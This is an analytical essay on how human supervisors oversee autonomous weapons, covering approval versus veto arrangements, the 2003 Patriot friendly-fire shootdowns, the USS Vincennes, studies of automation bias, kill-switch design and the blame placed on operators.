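A timer or a limit of two attacks works even if nobody notices a mistake, but a person looking at the camera image can often distinguish a funeral from a gun crew, which these limits cannot do. Armed forces therefore usually have someone supervise a weapon that finds its own targets and give that person a way to stop it. How much this protects anyone depends on what the supervisor can see and do in the seconds available. In 2003, American crews supervising a missile system shot down two aircraft from their own side.

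### Approving an attack and stopping one

Some weapons attack only when a human supervisor approves each attack, an arrangement engineers call "human in the loop". Others attack unless the supervisor intervenes, which is called "human on the loop". The American Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, offers both. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) explains that the system will not fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

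Requiring a supervisor's approval and giving her only a veto differ most when she does nothing. If she is asleep or confused, or if jamming has cut her link, a weapon that needs her approval does not fire, but a weapon she can only veto keeps attacking. Only the approval requirement is therefore fail-safe when she does not respond. Neither arrangement protects against her making the wrong decision.

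| What the supervisor needs | To approve each attack | To stop a weapon that is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check the target before the chance to attack passes | Enough to notice a mistake and react before the next attack |
| Information | Evidence about the target itself, beyond the software's label for it | The same, and a view of what the weapon has already hit |
| Authority | Freedom to refuse | Freedom to stop the weapon without asking a superior |
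| A working link | If it fails, the weapon holds its fire | If it fails, the weapon carries on |

In April 1999, an American aircrew over Serbia launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a mobile radar. An officer in the aircraft steered it using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre uses the case to show how a person can act as a fail-safe. But the officer was already concentrating on that one weapon because it could not hit a target unless he steered it. Someone supervising a weapon that steers itself may not be watching when a mistake becomes visible.

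A human supervisor needs enough information to notice when the software is wrong. Wood and Rebera describe software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the guard's screen had shown only the word "threat" and a position on a map, the guard could not have seen the mistake and might have approved the attack.

### How much damage a weapon does before anyone stops it

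Scharre defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do if it malfunctioned, before a person could correct it. He measures risk by this and the probability of failure. Damage potential depends on how dangerous each attack is, how quickly attacks follow one another, how much ammunition the weapon carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. An army also has to add up the damage potential of all its identical weapons, because they share the same flaws.

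Suppose a weapon starts attacking the wrong targets, one every two seconds, and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice, decide and send the order to stop. The weapon makes five wrongful attacks before it stops. If twenty weapons share the fault and start at the same moment, they make a hundred. In general, *N* weapons that each attack once every *t* seconds make about *N* × *T*/*t* attacks during a delay of *T* seconds.

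The total of 100 attacks is correct only if one switch stops all twenty weapons. If the supervisor has to stop them one by one, and each order after the first takes another two seconds, the last weapon keeps attacking for 48 seconds and the total rises to 290. Training might reduce her delay from ten seconds to eight, which would prevent 20 of the original 100 attacks. A lock that allows each weapon only two attacks until someone checks the results would prevent 60, and it would not depend on how quickly she reacts.

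If the supervisor had to approve every attack, the weapons would not kill anyone while she was deciding. But if twenty weapons each proposed a target every two seconds, she would receive 600 proposals a minute, and at ten seconds each she could check only six. The army could employ a hundred supervisors, accept far fewer attacks, or let her approve targets in batches without looking at each one, which is the cheapest option but makes her approval a formality.

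Designers can reduce what a supervisor has to check. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and automatically creates a no-fire zone around each one. An operator still has to confirm that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre approves of this division of labour because software tracks aircraft more precisely than people can, while the operator may notice something that nobody programmed it to expect. The arrangement suits C-RAM because few other things look like a mortar shell in flight. It would work much less well for a drone searching a town for gun crews.

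### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

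The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out eight contributory factors found by the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria based on the many types in use worldwide, not on those Iraq had, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all the coalition's aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly.

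The inquiry concluded that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait, and the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The three safeguards that failed together in the accident (the computer's identification, IFF and the human operator) were less independent than Scharre describes them. The computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a missile, and the inquiry found that a reply would have prevented the misidentification. The crew then relied on the computer's label and on the same missing reply. A single fault in the Tornado therefore weakened all three safeguards, much as one jammed slide disabled both fuses in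 the M85 bomblet.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. One launcher fired, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter that happened to be in the area, killing the pilot.

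It is less clear how long the tactical director had, or why the missile hit the fighter. Scharre writes that army investigators never established the reason, but Hawley thinks the missile's seeker found no ballistic missile at the predicted location and locked on to the nearest aircraft. In either case, a single command lifted the standby order for every launcher at once, and nobody then had to approve a target, although the order had looked like a human check on each attack.

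In a third incident, which Scharre dates to the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, without killing anyone. Scharre argues that people failed to prevent these accidents but stopped more from following, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible for the first accident, because other aircraft could easily have met the same broad criteria. But the measure commanders introduced to prevent a repetition did not prevent the second accident ten days later.

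The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without permission from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask for permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them. A supervisor with good information but no authority to fire can't stop a fast threat, so the rule protected friendly aircraft but left the troops on the ground exposed.

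### What the official reviews blamed

American Patriot crews engaged eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged the system's missile defence a substantial success. It blamed the shootdowns partly on weak links between air defence systems and on poor identification of friend or foe (IFF), which had already performed badly in many exercises. It also blamed the system's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions of this war.

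Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that the Patriots defended. If, for illustration, the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made only about one alarm in 220 false. A crew trained for the heavy attack rightly learns to believe nearly every alarm, but that habit is dangerous when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

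The army had done little to prepare Patriot crews to catch the computer's mistakes. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had repeatedly shown the computer misclassifying targets, but that this information did not reach operator training. The army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

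Hawley warns against laying too much blame on the operators, who did what the army had taught and rewarded. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, likewise told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the Tornado's loss (Caplin, 2004). That is true, but it can also be used to excuse everyone involved. The engineers who chose the broad criteria, the planners who routed aircraft without considering where the batteries were, and the commanders who kept the automatic mode all had far more than a minute to think.

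The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over a battery's actions. The army then began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications, and added more oversight to its firing procedures. In 2017, Hawley still thought the training was too short. He had also come to doubt whether people can do the job at all, because it requires them to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then immediately understand a complicated situation. General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, had described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

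### The USS Vincennes, where the data were right

Giving people more control would not have saved the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed from Bandar Abbas airport, and the airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator also associated it with a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport.

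The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly four times as long as the Patriot crew had. US Navy investigators, like Arkin later, suspected that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

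The Patriot crew trusted incorrect information from their computer, while the Vincennes crew misread accurate information from theirs. Teaching crews to distrust their equipment might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely. Better displays would help in both cases. The Aegis consoles showed the airliner's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether it was climbing. An upward arrow would have been harder to misread.

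### Whether people trust machines too much or too little

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unreasonable reluctance to use it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American political scientists, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both in an experiment published in 2024. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

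The results depended on how much participants knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the machine's advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could produce the most dangerous supervisors, because they would know enough to be impressed by the machine but too little to doubt it. However, the study did not test training. It compared people who already differed in what they knew and may have differed in other ways too.

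A newer laboratory study gives more reason to worry about excessive trust. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot commented on each choice. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in well over half the cases, although its opinions were random. Their initial identifications were mostly correct, but their final ones were substantially less accurate. The participants were not soldiers. The images were also deliberately hard to remember, so the study is a better guide to decisions under great uncertainty than to cases in which the supervisor can see the target clearly.

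People can also lose trust quickly. In experiments published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked American students to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs of an army training area with the help of an automated aid. The students expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students' trust recovered, even when it was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore make people rely on a machine more without helping them tell when it is wrong.

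Operators have sometimes been right to distrust their machines. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's missile warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The Patriot crew lacked this kind of independent reason to doubt their system, partly because their communications equipment had not arrived.

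These experiments do not show how often a trained crew in combat would approve a wrongful attack. They do suggest that a supervisor's trust depends on her experience, what others tell her about the machine and the last mistake she saw, none of which reliably indicates whether the present target is a mistake. An army could test how often each crew approves wrongful attacks by secretly inserting false targets into exercises, and a crew that approved nine out of ten would add very little protection.

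### Two objections to a kill switch

A kill switch lets a distant supervisor disable a robot that is otherwise acting on its own. Lin and colleagues raised two objections to the switch in their 2008 report. A supervisor presses it only after something has gone wrong, so pressing it cannot save the first victims. And an enemy who learns how to trigger the switch can disable the robot.

The objection that the off switch cannot save the first victims is correct, and better engineering cannot change that. Only a check before the attack could have saved them. The switch can still save later victims. If each of the twenty faulty weapons carries 50 rounds, they could make 1,000 attacks, and a supervisor who stops them after ten seconds, when they have made 100, prevents the other 900. To do this, she has to know that something is wrong. Scharre notes that the Patriot had no way of sensing that it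 had hit a friendly aircraft. A drone that attacked a funeral might likewise record that it had destroyed a gun crew. The supervisor therefore needs pictures taken after the strike or reports from people nearby, and if these take an hour to arrive, she won't know to stop the weapons until then.

Engineers can make it harder for an enemy to misuse the off switch. Encryption can make a false stop signal very hard to forge, and single-use codes prevent an enemy from replaying a recorded signal. A separate receiver that cuts power to the weapon will work even if the main computer has frozen. The stop can also lock the gun but let the robot drive home, so that an enemy who triggers it gains a pause in the shooting but does not capture the robot. Any one supervisor should be able to stop the weapon, but restarting it could require two people, because a wrong restart can kill people directly.

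Encryption does not prevent jamming, so designers have to decide what the robot does when no signal arrives. If it keeps attacking until it receives an order to stop, jamming or an accident can block that order. The alternative is a permission that expires unless the supervisor keeps renewing it. A robot that attacks every two seconds can make at most five attacks after losing its link if its permission lasts ten seconds, and at most thirty if it lasts 60 seconds. A shorter permission limits the harm more tightly, but brief interruptions will stop the robot more often, which can also lead to deaths.

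An army can design a robot to stop when its control link is jammed, which lets the enemy disable it, or to keep operating even though nobody can then stop it. Stopping is usually better for a drone over a town, but not for a gun defending a ship against missiles. The gun's crew are on board, however, so they can use a switch wired to the gun, which nobody can jam from a distance.

### The moral crumple zone

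When an attack goes wrong under human supervision, the supervisor is the obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that this person may have had very little control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology and its makers.

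One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off four hours into the flight. Scharre points out that the aircraft was flying normally then and that the pilots took only eleven seconds to realise they had lost their airspeed readings. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft. Elish is concerned that an account of the pilots' mistakes can leave out the role of the automation, which had given them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control without warning.

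The operator may also be partly at fault. The self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to intervene. American accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact without recognising her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved blame for not watching the road, but it was much less fair that she alone faced criminal charges.

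The army board that investigated the F/A-18's loss recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after its launch, because it thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The investigators knew that the missile had killed an American pilot and could search the records for the signs that mattered, while the director had to pick them out believing that a ballistic missile was on its way.

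Blaming a supervisor is fair only if a competent person with the same training, display, time and authority would have had a good chance of recognising the mistake and stopping the attack. It is not enough that the correct information existed somewhere in the system or that a button was within reach. Investigators could test this by putting other trained crews through a simulation of the incident without telling them how it ended. If most of them also fire, the fault lies mainly with the job. If most hold their fire, the supervisor bears more of the blame, though she may have been unlucky in a way that the other crews were not.

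By this standard, the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado deserve little blame. The case for blaming the Vincennes crew is stronger because they had more time and correct data. Yet the US defence secretary decided not to discipline anyone, so blame does not reliably go to the people who had the most control.

Fear of harsh punishment may keep supervisors alert and prevent distractions like Vasquez's phone, but it cannot give them information that the display does not show, or more time when they have only ten seconds. A supervisor who expects punishment for every wrong attack may also stop the weapon whenever she is unsure, and her superiors may then punish her for that. Hawley writes that officials have treated little more than a "warm body" at the console as enough to meet the American requirement for "positive human control." An army that only wants someone to sit at the console has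 no right to blame that person for failing to do more.

The person who designed or approved the arrangement often had the control that the supervisor lacked. In the example of the twenty weapons, the supervisor cannot fairly be blamed for the first hundred attacks, because no one who needs ten seconds to respond could have prevented them. She can be blamed for later attacks if she saw what was happening and did not press the switch. Whoever decided that one person could safely supervise twenty such fast weapons is responsible for that arrangement.
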